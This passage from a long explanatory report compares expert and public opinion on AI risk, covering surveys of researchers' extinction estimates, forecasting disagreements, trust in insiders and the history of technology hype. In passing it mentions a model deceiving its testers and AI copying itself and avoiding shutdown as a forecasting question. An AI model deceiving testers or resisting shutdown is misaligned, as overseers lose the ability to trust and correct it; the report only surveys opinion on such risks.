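| Highly concerned about job losses from AI | 25% | 56% |
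| Would trust AI with important decisions | 51% | 13% |
| Worried that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |

Experts were far more hopeful than the public, but just as likely to worry about weak regulation. While 39% of experts expected job losses, 25% were highly concerned about them, so at least 14% expected losses without being highly concerned. People who build or study AI have less to fear from it than truck drivers do, so the gap between experts and the public isn't only a difference in knowledge.

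Pew's expert group also contained many more men than women, and 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. But this imbalance explains little of the gap between experts and the public. If half the experts had been women, about 50% of the group would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%, still roughly three times the public's 17%.

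Nearly 80% of the experts thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of the public said they did. The two groups probably mean different things by "AI". Someone who knows that AI filters spam and chooses which posts appear on social media counts those uses, while someone who doesn't know this counts only the times they opened a chatbot.

In the second comparison, Philipp Brauner of RWTH Aachen University and four colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academics, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from tutoring students to destroying humanity (*Charting the AI perception gap*, 2026). Each participant rated a random selection of these on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad overall. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different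 visions of an automated future*, reports that the academics on average found the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in predicting how good an expert would judge a scenario. The public gave risks much more weight than experts did. Suppose two people agree that a medical chatbot scores 20 for benefit and 40 for risk. A person who weighs the two equally will oppose it (20 − 40 = −20), while one who triples the benefit will support it (60 − 40 = +20). Teaching them more about the chatbot would change nothing if they already agree on the scores, so the deficit model cannot explain their disagreement.

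However, the statistics can't show that people weigh benefits against risks in this way. In both groups, people who saw a large benefit tended to see a small risk. Psychologists call this pattern the affect heuristic, in which a general feeling about something influences every judgment of it. The ratings may all come from that feeling.

Brauner and his colleagues collected their data in early 2023, so the study is older than its publication date suggests. An earlier version, Brauner (2024), *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, described the 119 academics as "elites shaping AI development". That description seems too grand for most of them, since companies in the United States and China build the leading systems. An older comparison, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, used an even looser method,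 drawing its experts from what the centre called a non-scientific canvass. In that comparison, experts and the public both put privacy at the top of their worries. This may be their most robust point of agreement, given that heavy users and non-users of AI differ little about it.

### Hopeful people who fear extinction

Experts who expect AI to have a positive effect may still worry that it could cause human extinction. A question about whether AI will be good or bad is about the most likely outcome, while a question about extinction is about a small chance of the worst one. An expert who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will improve life and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone can truthfully tell Pew that she expects a positive effect. The German study does show calmer experts, since its academics thought existential threats very unlikely while the public took them seriously.

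Many AI researchers are optimistic about advanced AI but still think it could end in catastrophe. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

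No survey has asked large samples of both leading AI researchers and the public the same question about extinction at the same time, so even the closest comparison is rough. In The Argument's 2026 poll, 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely. Most researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance well below one half, so few of them would have called it likely. But a 10% chance of everyone dying would be an enormous risk in any other industry, so a worried voter and a researcher who calls the voter's fear exaggerated may want the same precautions.

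### Five surveys, five pictures

Surveys give very different impressions of how worried AI researchers are. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries to answer the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, although more mentioned losing control of AI or failing to align it with human aims.

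This doesn't contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues. When asked what worries them *most*, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name disinformation, which is already happening. Asking for a probability of extinction makes everyone consider it, including people who would never have brought it up. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected that many of the 2023 questions came from an existential-risk perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that AI able to outdo humans at every task will be built. Another researcher later regretted taking part.

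Wording had a large effect even on a question about dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The 69-year gap shows how unsettled the forecasts were, even among people who publish on the subject.

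Newer surveys have mostly found more concern, but they questioned different people. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts about 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's (MIT Sloan describes the study). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and put the chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions at about one in five.

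If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Hardly any expert puts the chance that high. Either the risks overlap a great deal, so that one disaster would count under several headings, or people asked for 24 probabilities use "10%" to mean something like "it could happen".

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed another group of experts, national security professionals. Of those surveyed, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050, and 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Their median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was 2032. Among those who gave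 both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and a level of risk they found acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable AI systems. Taken at face value, this puts researchers close to the public, since 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast. Such agreement would contrast with the wide gaps between the two groups that Pew found in 2024.

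The survey may not represent all researchers, because only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted replied, which is normal for busy professionals. If 52% of those who replied wanted a slowdown, the share among everyone contacted could be anything from 8% to 93%. Those extremes are unlikely, but a moderate bias is plausible. If researchers who wanted a slowdown were twice as likely to reply as those who didn't, a true share of 35% would appear as 52% in the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this sort of bias and found that most demographic groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about bias by age or region, but less so about bias by opinion, because nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply.

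A panel avoids part of this difficulty because the same people answer repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with good records. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in forecasts came from experts disagreeing with one another. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which the institute could measure because it asked for ranges as well as single numbers. When a news programme invites an optimist and a pessimist, viewers see the disagreement but not that each guest might privately think the other has a fair chance of being right.

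The panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting, which many readers would have taken as a sign that the heads were exaggerating. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. If the experts' 60% were spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance in the first year would be about 6%. One result doesn't prove that the panel was too cautious about everything, but it is a reason not to assume that more moderate forecasters are more reliable. The institute had already published revised forecasts that spring in *Experts and Superforecasters Update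 Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Survey results about what AI can do go out of date even faster. In 2025, 79% of the researchers in one survey said that perceptions of AI's capabilities didn't match reality, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. A reader who remembers that headline is relying on a judgment about systems that companies have since replaced several times.

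### What the disagreement is about

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak tried to find exactly where speakers disagree about AI risk. They took conversations on the subject from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme that has hosted many leading researchers, and used several language models to break each speaker's argument into premises. They sorted the premises into four types: definitional (what a word such as "intelligence" means), factual (how things are), causal (what leads to what) and moral (what is good or bad).

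Researchers found that people who feared extinction from AI and people who didn't mostly shared the same moral premises. Their deepest disagreements were about cause and effect. Those who weren't worried thought engineers design AI and can therefore correct it, while those who were worried thought a very complex system develops behaviour that its makers did not design and may not foresee. On jobs, one side expected AI to destroy some kinds of work and create others, as earlier machines had, and the other thought this pattern would fail this time.

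Experts disagree about jobs in much the same way as the ordinary Americans and Canadians Magistro and her colleagues studied, some of whom thought AI would help workers while others thought it would replace them. Experts can defend their views at greater length, but their causal reasoning is similar. This would explain why listening to more experts doesn't settle the question for non-experts, who come away with better arguments for both views.

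Podcast guests are a small and unrepresentative sample, and a language model can misclassify their premises. Moral disagreement may also be harder to spot than the other types. For example, two speakers can agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether a 2% chance of it is acceptable in exchange for curing cancer. The national security survey hints at this distinction because it included separate questions about the risk people expected and the risk they would accept.

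For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists on the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Neither side had changed its view much by the end, when the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

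The participants had plenty of time to clear up misunderstandings, so those don't explain the disagreement. They also found no near-term event that would settle it. The most useful question they found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Even learning the answer to that would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

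Suppose the testers report something that both sides agree is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the worried person should go from 20% to 71%, and the sceptic from 0.12% to 1.2%. Both have raised their odds tenfold, and neither has been stubborn, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't to reach the 20% at which the worried person began, and a single laboratory report is rarely that strong.

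The sceptics had started with such low estimates because they thought that predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, that societies change slowly, and that anyone who forecasts extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried participants thought that the arrival of something cleverer than humans has no precedent, so the record of past predictions has little bearing on it. Much of the disagreement was about how soon AI might do serious harm. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics putting the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried participants at 40%.

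### Who thinks what

On some questions, experts' opinions vary with where they work and what sex they are, which suggests that evidence alone doesn't explain their views. Field is also a clear predictor. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament couldn't show whether the specialists' greater knowledge of AI or the superforecasters' greater knowledge of forecasting matters more for predictions over 80 years.

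Experts in universities and in industry differ on questions about AI companies. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were even more likely than the public to insist on explicit permission from whoever created the data. Academics and people in industry did not visibly differ on extinction, which 3% of each group named as their worst worry.

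This is weak evidence against the common suspicion that company staff play down the risk of catastrophe to protect their salaries, because a difference would be hard to detect when the figure is as low as 3%.

The 27-point gap between men and women among Pew's experts is larger than most gaps between political parties in polls about AI. Nobody has shown what causes it, but it can't be a lack of technical knowledge in the usual sense, because all of these women had spoken or published at AI conferences. Experts' views have also varied by region. In a 2016 survey by Grace and other colleagues, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to surpass humans at every task within about 30 years, while those who took theirs in North America expected it within about 74.

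There is much less evidence about age. Of the three people who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the oldest (Hinton, born in 1947) and the youngest (Bengio, born in 1964) warn of extinction from AI, while LeCun, born in 1960, dismissed that risk during his years at Meta. Their views fit their employers better than their ages, since Bengio stayed at a university and Hinton left Google in 2023, but three people are too few to establish a pattern.

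### Everyone has a motive

Critics can accuse any expert of holding an opinion because of what they stand to gain, though the usual targets are companies and campaigners. An academic who studies bias in hiring software loses attention when politicians talk about killer machines, and a professor who has spent thirty years on a rival method may not want to hear that large language models work. Superforecasters have reputations for staying calm, which they may want to protect, and national security professionals are trained to find threats.

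Some of these people may be reasoning toward the conclusion they want. But their jobs and opinions would be linked even if none of them were, because people choose work that fits what they already believe. As with the political experiments, researchers can't separate the effect of people's wishes from that of their earlier beliefs by surveying them after they have chosen a job. They would need to question students before they chose a career and again some years later.

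Accusing an expert of bias also doesn't refute their argument. If a donor-funded researcher says that a model deceived its testers, other testers can check. An expert's interests matter most when outsiders can't check the claim, and many claims about AI are of this kind.

A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's own interest. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Slower development would presumably cost these people money, so by the model of trust described earlier, their warning should count for more than the same words from a campaigner.

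A determined cynic could answer that the signatories didn't offer to stop. They asked for a system that would bind all companies and countries, which would hurt each company much less than stopping alone. The statement also says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which might please investors. But cynicism doesn't easily explain the people who definitely gave something up, such as the researchers who resigned with warnings that September. Nor does it easily explain Paul Christiano, who has long worried about AI and joined OpenAI's board that month. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said on joining that he shared fears about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement, an unusual way for a new director to promote the firm.

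### Whom people trust

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 24% of Americans trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot or some. Several of those leaders had called for caution by then, so either their warnings had gained them little trust or trust in them had been even lower before.

People who distrust the heads of AI companies may still trust scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked Americans the same questions about scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists. The questions cover whether the scientists are credible and prudent, avoid bias, correct their mistakes, and do work that benefits people like the respondent. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), by Dror Walter and colleagues, reports that people had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of either other group. The gap was widest on prudence, because many thought that work on AI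 was having unintended consequences. Opinions of AI scientists were also less divided by party than opinions of climate scientists.

A person can think that AI researchers are brilliant but reckless, as people once thought of some nuclear physicists. Someone with that view will believe a researcher who says that a new model can do something alarming, because that is a matter of skill. They won't believe the same researcher's assurance that everything is under control, because that also depends on prudence. If many people think this way, they judge AI scientists' skill and prudence separately, which would help explain why the public readily accepts bad news from experts who are mostly optimistic.

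People who distrust the companies have little else to rely on. Clear majorities of both parties have little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue. They quote a junior-high science teacher in Utah frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation: "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want."

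### When the informed are also the interested

Hardwig's advice to defer to people who know more works best when those people have no stake in the answer. On climate change, most of the leading experts work at universities, and oil companies don't have better temperature data than they do. AI companies, however, have evidence that outsiders lack. They can test a model for months before anyone else sees it, and they know how they trained it and what went wrong. A professor who owns no shares in these companies may be more honest about AI but know less.

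A listener therefore has to choose between an informed speaker and an independent one, and the better choice depends on what the speaker says. Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 20% likely to be real. An insider knows for certain whether it is. If it isn't, she says so. If it is, she offers false reassurance 70% of the time because her company wants her to. An outsider is always honest but has only public information, and is right 65% of the time.

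| Speaker | Belief in the danger after reassurance | Belief in the danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Insider who never exaggerates | 15% | 100% |
| Insider who warns of a danger that isn't real 10% of the time | 16% | 43% |
| Honest outsider, right 65% of the time | 12% | 32% |

A well-informed insider's reassurance is slightly weaker evidence than a half-informed outsider's, but her warning is much stronger evidence. In the middle row, she raises a false alarm one time in ten, perhaps to make her product sound powerful, and her warning no longer proves that the danger is real but leaves its probability somewhat below 50%. The middle row or a lower one applies to a listener who suspects the companies of hype, as the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups may have.

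Like Ann and Ben, two listeners who differ only about how often insiders exaggerate can reach very different conclusions, and more statements from insiders won't settle their disagreement. It would help to give independent people the insiders' information, just as drug companies must give regulators their trial data. The outsider in the bottom row would then be right much more than 65% of the time, and would still have no product to sell. But a tester who needs a company's permission to see its models has something to lose by offending it.

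## Hype and backlash in the history of technology and AI

People can judge how often insiders exaggerate by looking at what became of their earlier promises. Hype is publicity that raises expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. The backlash can come from disappointment, when the technology does less than promised, or from opposition, when people dislike what it does. An office worker who gave up on a chatbot because it invented a source is disappointed, while a colleague who fears that it will take her job opposes it partly because it works.

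### Gartner's curve

The best-known theory of hype is the hype cycle, introduced in 1995 by Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology. It is a curve of expectations that rise steeply, collapse into disappointment and then climb again more slowly. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes what happens at each stage. The table uses Gartner's current names for the stages.

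| Stage | What happens | Use of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity | Laboratory prototypes, usually nothing on sale |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The press reports successes, small companies rush in and a few businesses try expensive early products | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press loses interest and suppliers merge or close | Less than 5% of the intended users |
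| Slope of enlightenment | Businesses learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers sell improved versions | Rises toward 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Most businesses adopt it | Grows fastest, from about 30% |

In this account, the curve rises first because journalists speculate about the technology, and again later because products improve. Linden and Fenn thought most technologies followed the pattern because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". They advised businesses against buying a technology because it was fashionable or ignoring it because it had gone out of fashion.

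Linden and Fenn allowed for many exceptions to Gartner's hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Ghosts" work but never find enough buyers, and some technologies become extinct before they reach the plateau. A "phoenix" keeps moving between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and their examples included artificial intelligence. With so many exceptions, hardly any technology's history could contradict the theory. Gartner's analysts also decide by consensus where each technology belongs on the curve, and the same technology can appear at different points on different charts.

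### The technologies that never came back

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, tested the curve against Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying, though perhaps without Gartner's model. van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, found that patterns varied a lot between internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For example, the hope that medicine will one day cure inherited diseases can survive the failure of a particular gene therapy.

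The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every Gartner hype cycle chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. In a passage quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he concluded that the typical technology doesn't follow the cycle and that people think it does because they misremember. The critic David Gerard noticed that some technologies vanish from later charts. Others first appear late in the cycle, such as the smartphone, which entered in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment without ever having had a peak.

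The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, from August 2024, extended Mullany's work. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through a trough of despondency to widespread use. Of the technologies that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover.

Suppose both estimates describe the same 100 technologies. If the 20 that recovered are four in ten of those that fell, then 50 fell and 30 never came back. The other 50 never had a slump, and many of them became widely used. Someone who looks at the technologies around her today and remembers which ones people once mocked will think only of the 20 that recovered. She will forget the 30 that failed and conclude that slumps pass.

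These counts also have a weakness, because they rely on Gartner's opinion of where each technology stood. But they are enough to undermine the common argument among AI enthusiasts that a slump is just a stage every great invention goes through. They also undermine the common argument among sceptics that a slump proves failure, since four in ten technologies recover from one.

### Why it pays to exaggerate

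In the hype cycle model, exaggeration is a mistake that people later correct. Sociologists who study expectations argue that it serves a function. Mads Borup and three colleagues set out this approach in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a paper on corporate visions of artificial general intelligence, summarises their argument that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true.

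*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes how promises and funding can build on each other in repeated rounds. Scientists begin with a vague promise, for example that computers will diagnose disease. Funders who like the idea ask for something more specific, such as a program that reads chest X-rays. The scientists receive money and some protection from competing demands while they work on it, and the results lead to a new, more precise promise. The gap between promise and technology may shrink with each round, but it doesn't always.

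Exaggeration also carries little risk for the people who do it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They pointed out that entrepreneurs gain immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the harm if the promise fails years later. Scientists can be cautious in the laboratory and confident with investors without feeling any contradiction.

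In Brown and Michael's interviews and focus groups, certainty also depended on distance from the research. Scientists who did the work knew how often experiments failed, so they were unsure of the research's future. People who hoped to use the results were more confident. People further away, who objected on moral grounds or backed a rival treatment, were also doubtful. Brown and Michael took this pattern from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called it the certainty trough because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

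A non-expert who buys AI tools for an office may therefore be more confident in them than the engineers who built them. But AI does not fit this pattern neatly. In Grace and colleagues' survey, AI researchers were hopeful on the whole but gave catastrophe a real chance, and in Pew's comparison, experts were far more optimistic than the public.

If promises help bring about what they predict, the line between hype and forecast is less clear. In 2023, people had good reason to discount grand claims about AI from speakers who were raising money, but that money paid for much of the computing and research behind later systems. Disappointment can also be self-fulfilling, because a field that loses its funding makes less progress, which then seems to justify the loss.

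### Panics and protests

A technology can also attract fear from the start. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben described how novels, radio, television, video games and smartphones each in turn made adults worry, mainly about children. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

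Orben's cycle has four stages. First, a new technology spreads among young people and the public becomes alarmed. Politicians then ask scientists for answers, so that they can respond without acting at once. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory that carries over from radio to television or from television to phones. Before they have good evidence, a newer technology arrives, the public starts worrying about that instead, and the cycle begins again.

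Her main complaint was that research repeats itself and gives governments little help in time. Other people use the same history to argue that current fears will look silly too. They make the enthusiast's mistake in reverse, because a list of past panics includes only the worries that came to little. People also worried about leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes, but nobody calls that panic, because those worries were justified.

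In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Americans' children would enjoy electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear power stations turned out to be expensive, and utilities were already cancelling them before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Each station also gave opponents a visible target and nearby residents an obvious reason to join them. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued in *Media Coverage and Public Opinion on Scientific Controversies* (1981) that opposition to a technology rises when the press covers the dispute heavily, even if the coverage is balanced, and falls when coverage fades. On his account, readers remember that experts are arguing about danger and decide to be careful.

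American farmers adopted genetically modified crops within a few years, with little public argument. In Britain, shipments of modified soya arrived in late 1996, months after the government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people who ate beef. Ministers had long said beef was safe, so British shoppers had a recent reason to distrust official assurances about food. By 1999 the main supermarkets were removing modified ingredients. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The crops were the same, so their properties can't explain why Europeans and Americans reacted so differently.

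In 2004, Borup and Konrad observed that risks had played only a minor role in expectations of nanotechnology but seemed to be growing more important. A public dispute never followed, though the experiment by Kahan and his colleagues had suggested one was possible. Nanotechnology had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and most people never saw a building or a label they could object to.

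These cases all differ from Gartner's hype cycle, in which the public turns away because products fail. Genetically modified soya worked as its makers said it would, and its strongest opponents objected to what it was designed to do.

### Seventy years of promises about AI

AI has disappointed people more than once. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They predicted that ten people working for two months could make significant progress on getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent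 Alpöge found with Claude came 59 years after the deadline.

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the British government's main funder of science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion on AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of AI had produced the large effects its founders had promised. He saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain, but not in attempts to join the two by building general-purpose robots.

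Lighthill's main technical objection was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a typical position. A program that examines every line of play must consider 1,225 sequences (35²) if each side moves once, and about 1.8 billion (35⁶) if each side moves three times. Researchers disputed his judgment of the field, but the Council cut support for AI at most British universities.

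American military funding also shrank in the 1970s, and people later called the period an AI winter. A second boom followed in the 1980s, built on expert systems, programs containing thousands of rules that specialists had helped to write by hand. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and another winter began. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) notes that hype helped cause these winters. In 2003, Linden and Fenn called AI a phoenix and counted expert systems among the technologies that had shrunk to niche uses.

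The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 started the present AI boom, and within two years commentators were announcing the boom's end. In 2023, Gartner placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at the top of its Hype Cycle curve. A year later, Gartner showed it sliding toward the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). In August 2024, Gartner (2024) said the technology was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, expected the hype to continue for a while and saw this as the problem. In September, Hiltzik (2024), in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, wrote that companies were finding AI less useful than they had hoped and that developers had not stopped chatbots from making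 things up.

Talk of an AI plateau and an AI bubble grew in 2025. That August, many users found OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 disappointing, Sam Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 95% of the organisations they had studied got no return from generative AI. People confused the two ideas, but a plateau would mean that AI had nearly stopped improving, while a bubble would mean that investors had paid too much for it.

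Results in 2026 refuted the claim that AI progress had reached a plateau. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects, such as design work that a client once paid for, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

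AI could be a financial bubble even if the technology works. Investors lost fortunes on British railway shares in the 1840s, although the railways went on to transform the country. Businesses also adopt AI more slowly than laboratories develop it. Gartner (2026) found that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and expected companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Its analysts added that businesses now worried less about whether the models were capable than about whether products built on them were reliable and worth the cost.

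Public opinion didn't follow the hype curve either. Gallup found that attitudes to AI became less favourable in 2026, the year AI made its greatest advances. If people had turned against AI because it disappointed them, their attitudes should have become more favourable as it improved.

### What the press passes on

Most non-experts hear these promises from journalists. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported on the perceptron, an early neural network built for the US Navy. The Navy expected it to lead to a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In a demonstration, the perceptron learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

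Journalists rarely invent such claims themselves. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research behind them and the news stories that followed. Of the press releases, 33% claimed a cause where the study had found only a correlation. When a press release did this, 81% of the news stories did the same, compared with 18% when the press release was accurate. Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to receive coverage, so the exaggeration seems to have gained the universities little. The study could not show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, though journalists working to a deadline often rely on them.

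News coverage of AI depends heavily on companies. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles published over eight months by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about a company's products, plans or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about the economy and national security, and left-leaning ones more about discrimination and privacy. Depending on the outlet, readers would have learned to think of AI as an opportunity, a race or a problem of fairness before they had used a chatbot.

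Press coverage of AI was hopeful for most of its history. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of the *New York Times* and found that articles were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, although worries about losing control of it had grown. *How ChatGPT changed the media's narratives on AI* (2024) covers 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, relied more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. On Mazur's theory, the increase in coverage alone should have made readers more worried. Americans did become more concerned in 2023, but they were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, so it is unclear from the timing whether coverage or use mattered more.

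The press also favours technologies that make a good picture. In the 1980s industrial robots dominated public discussion of automation, while programmable logic controllers, the electronic boxes that run much factory machinery, received little attention despite their large effect on work. Words can have a similar effect. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* argues that verbs such as "think" and "understand" lead audiences to credit AI with abilities it lacks. Some of those abilities are harder to deny now that AI has found a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859, but readers still can't tell from the word "think" whether a journalist is describing a search through possible answers or something like a mind.

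All of these studies measure what journalists wrote, not what readers believed afterwards. When Battiston and colleagues tested how single speeches about AI changed opinion, most of the effect had disappeared after two months.

### How hype could divide non-experts

Hype could divide people because they form their opinions of AI at different times. Suppose one person formed her opinion in October 2025, when the best system failed at 39 of every 40 freelance projects, and another formed his in November 2026. Both were right at the time, but if neither looks again, they will disagree for years about a fact that either could easily check. People can also draw different conclusions from the same month's figure, since a system that succeeds at 41% of projects fails at 59%.

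In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person, because they lost confidence in it faster than in the person after a mistake. This suggests that an early bad experience can put people off a tool that would serve them well. The study doesn't show whether the effect lasts for years or survives a visible improvement in the tool. A survey could look for a lasting effect by asking people who don't use chatbots when they last tried one and what went wrong.

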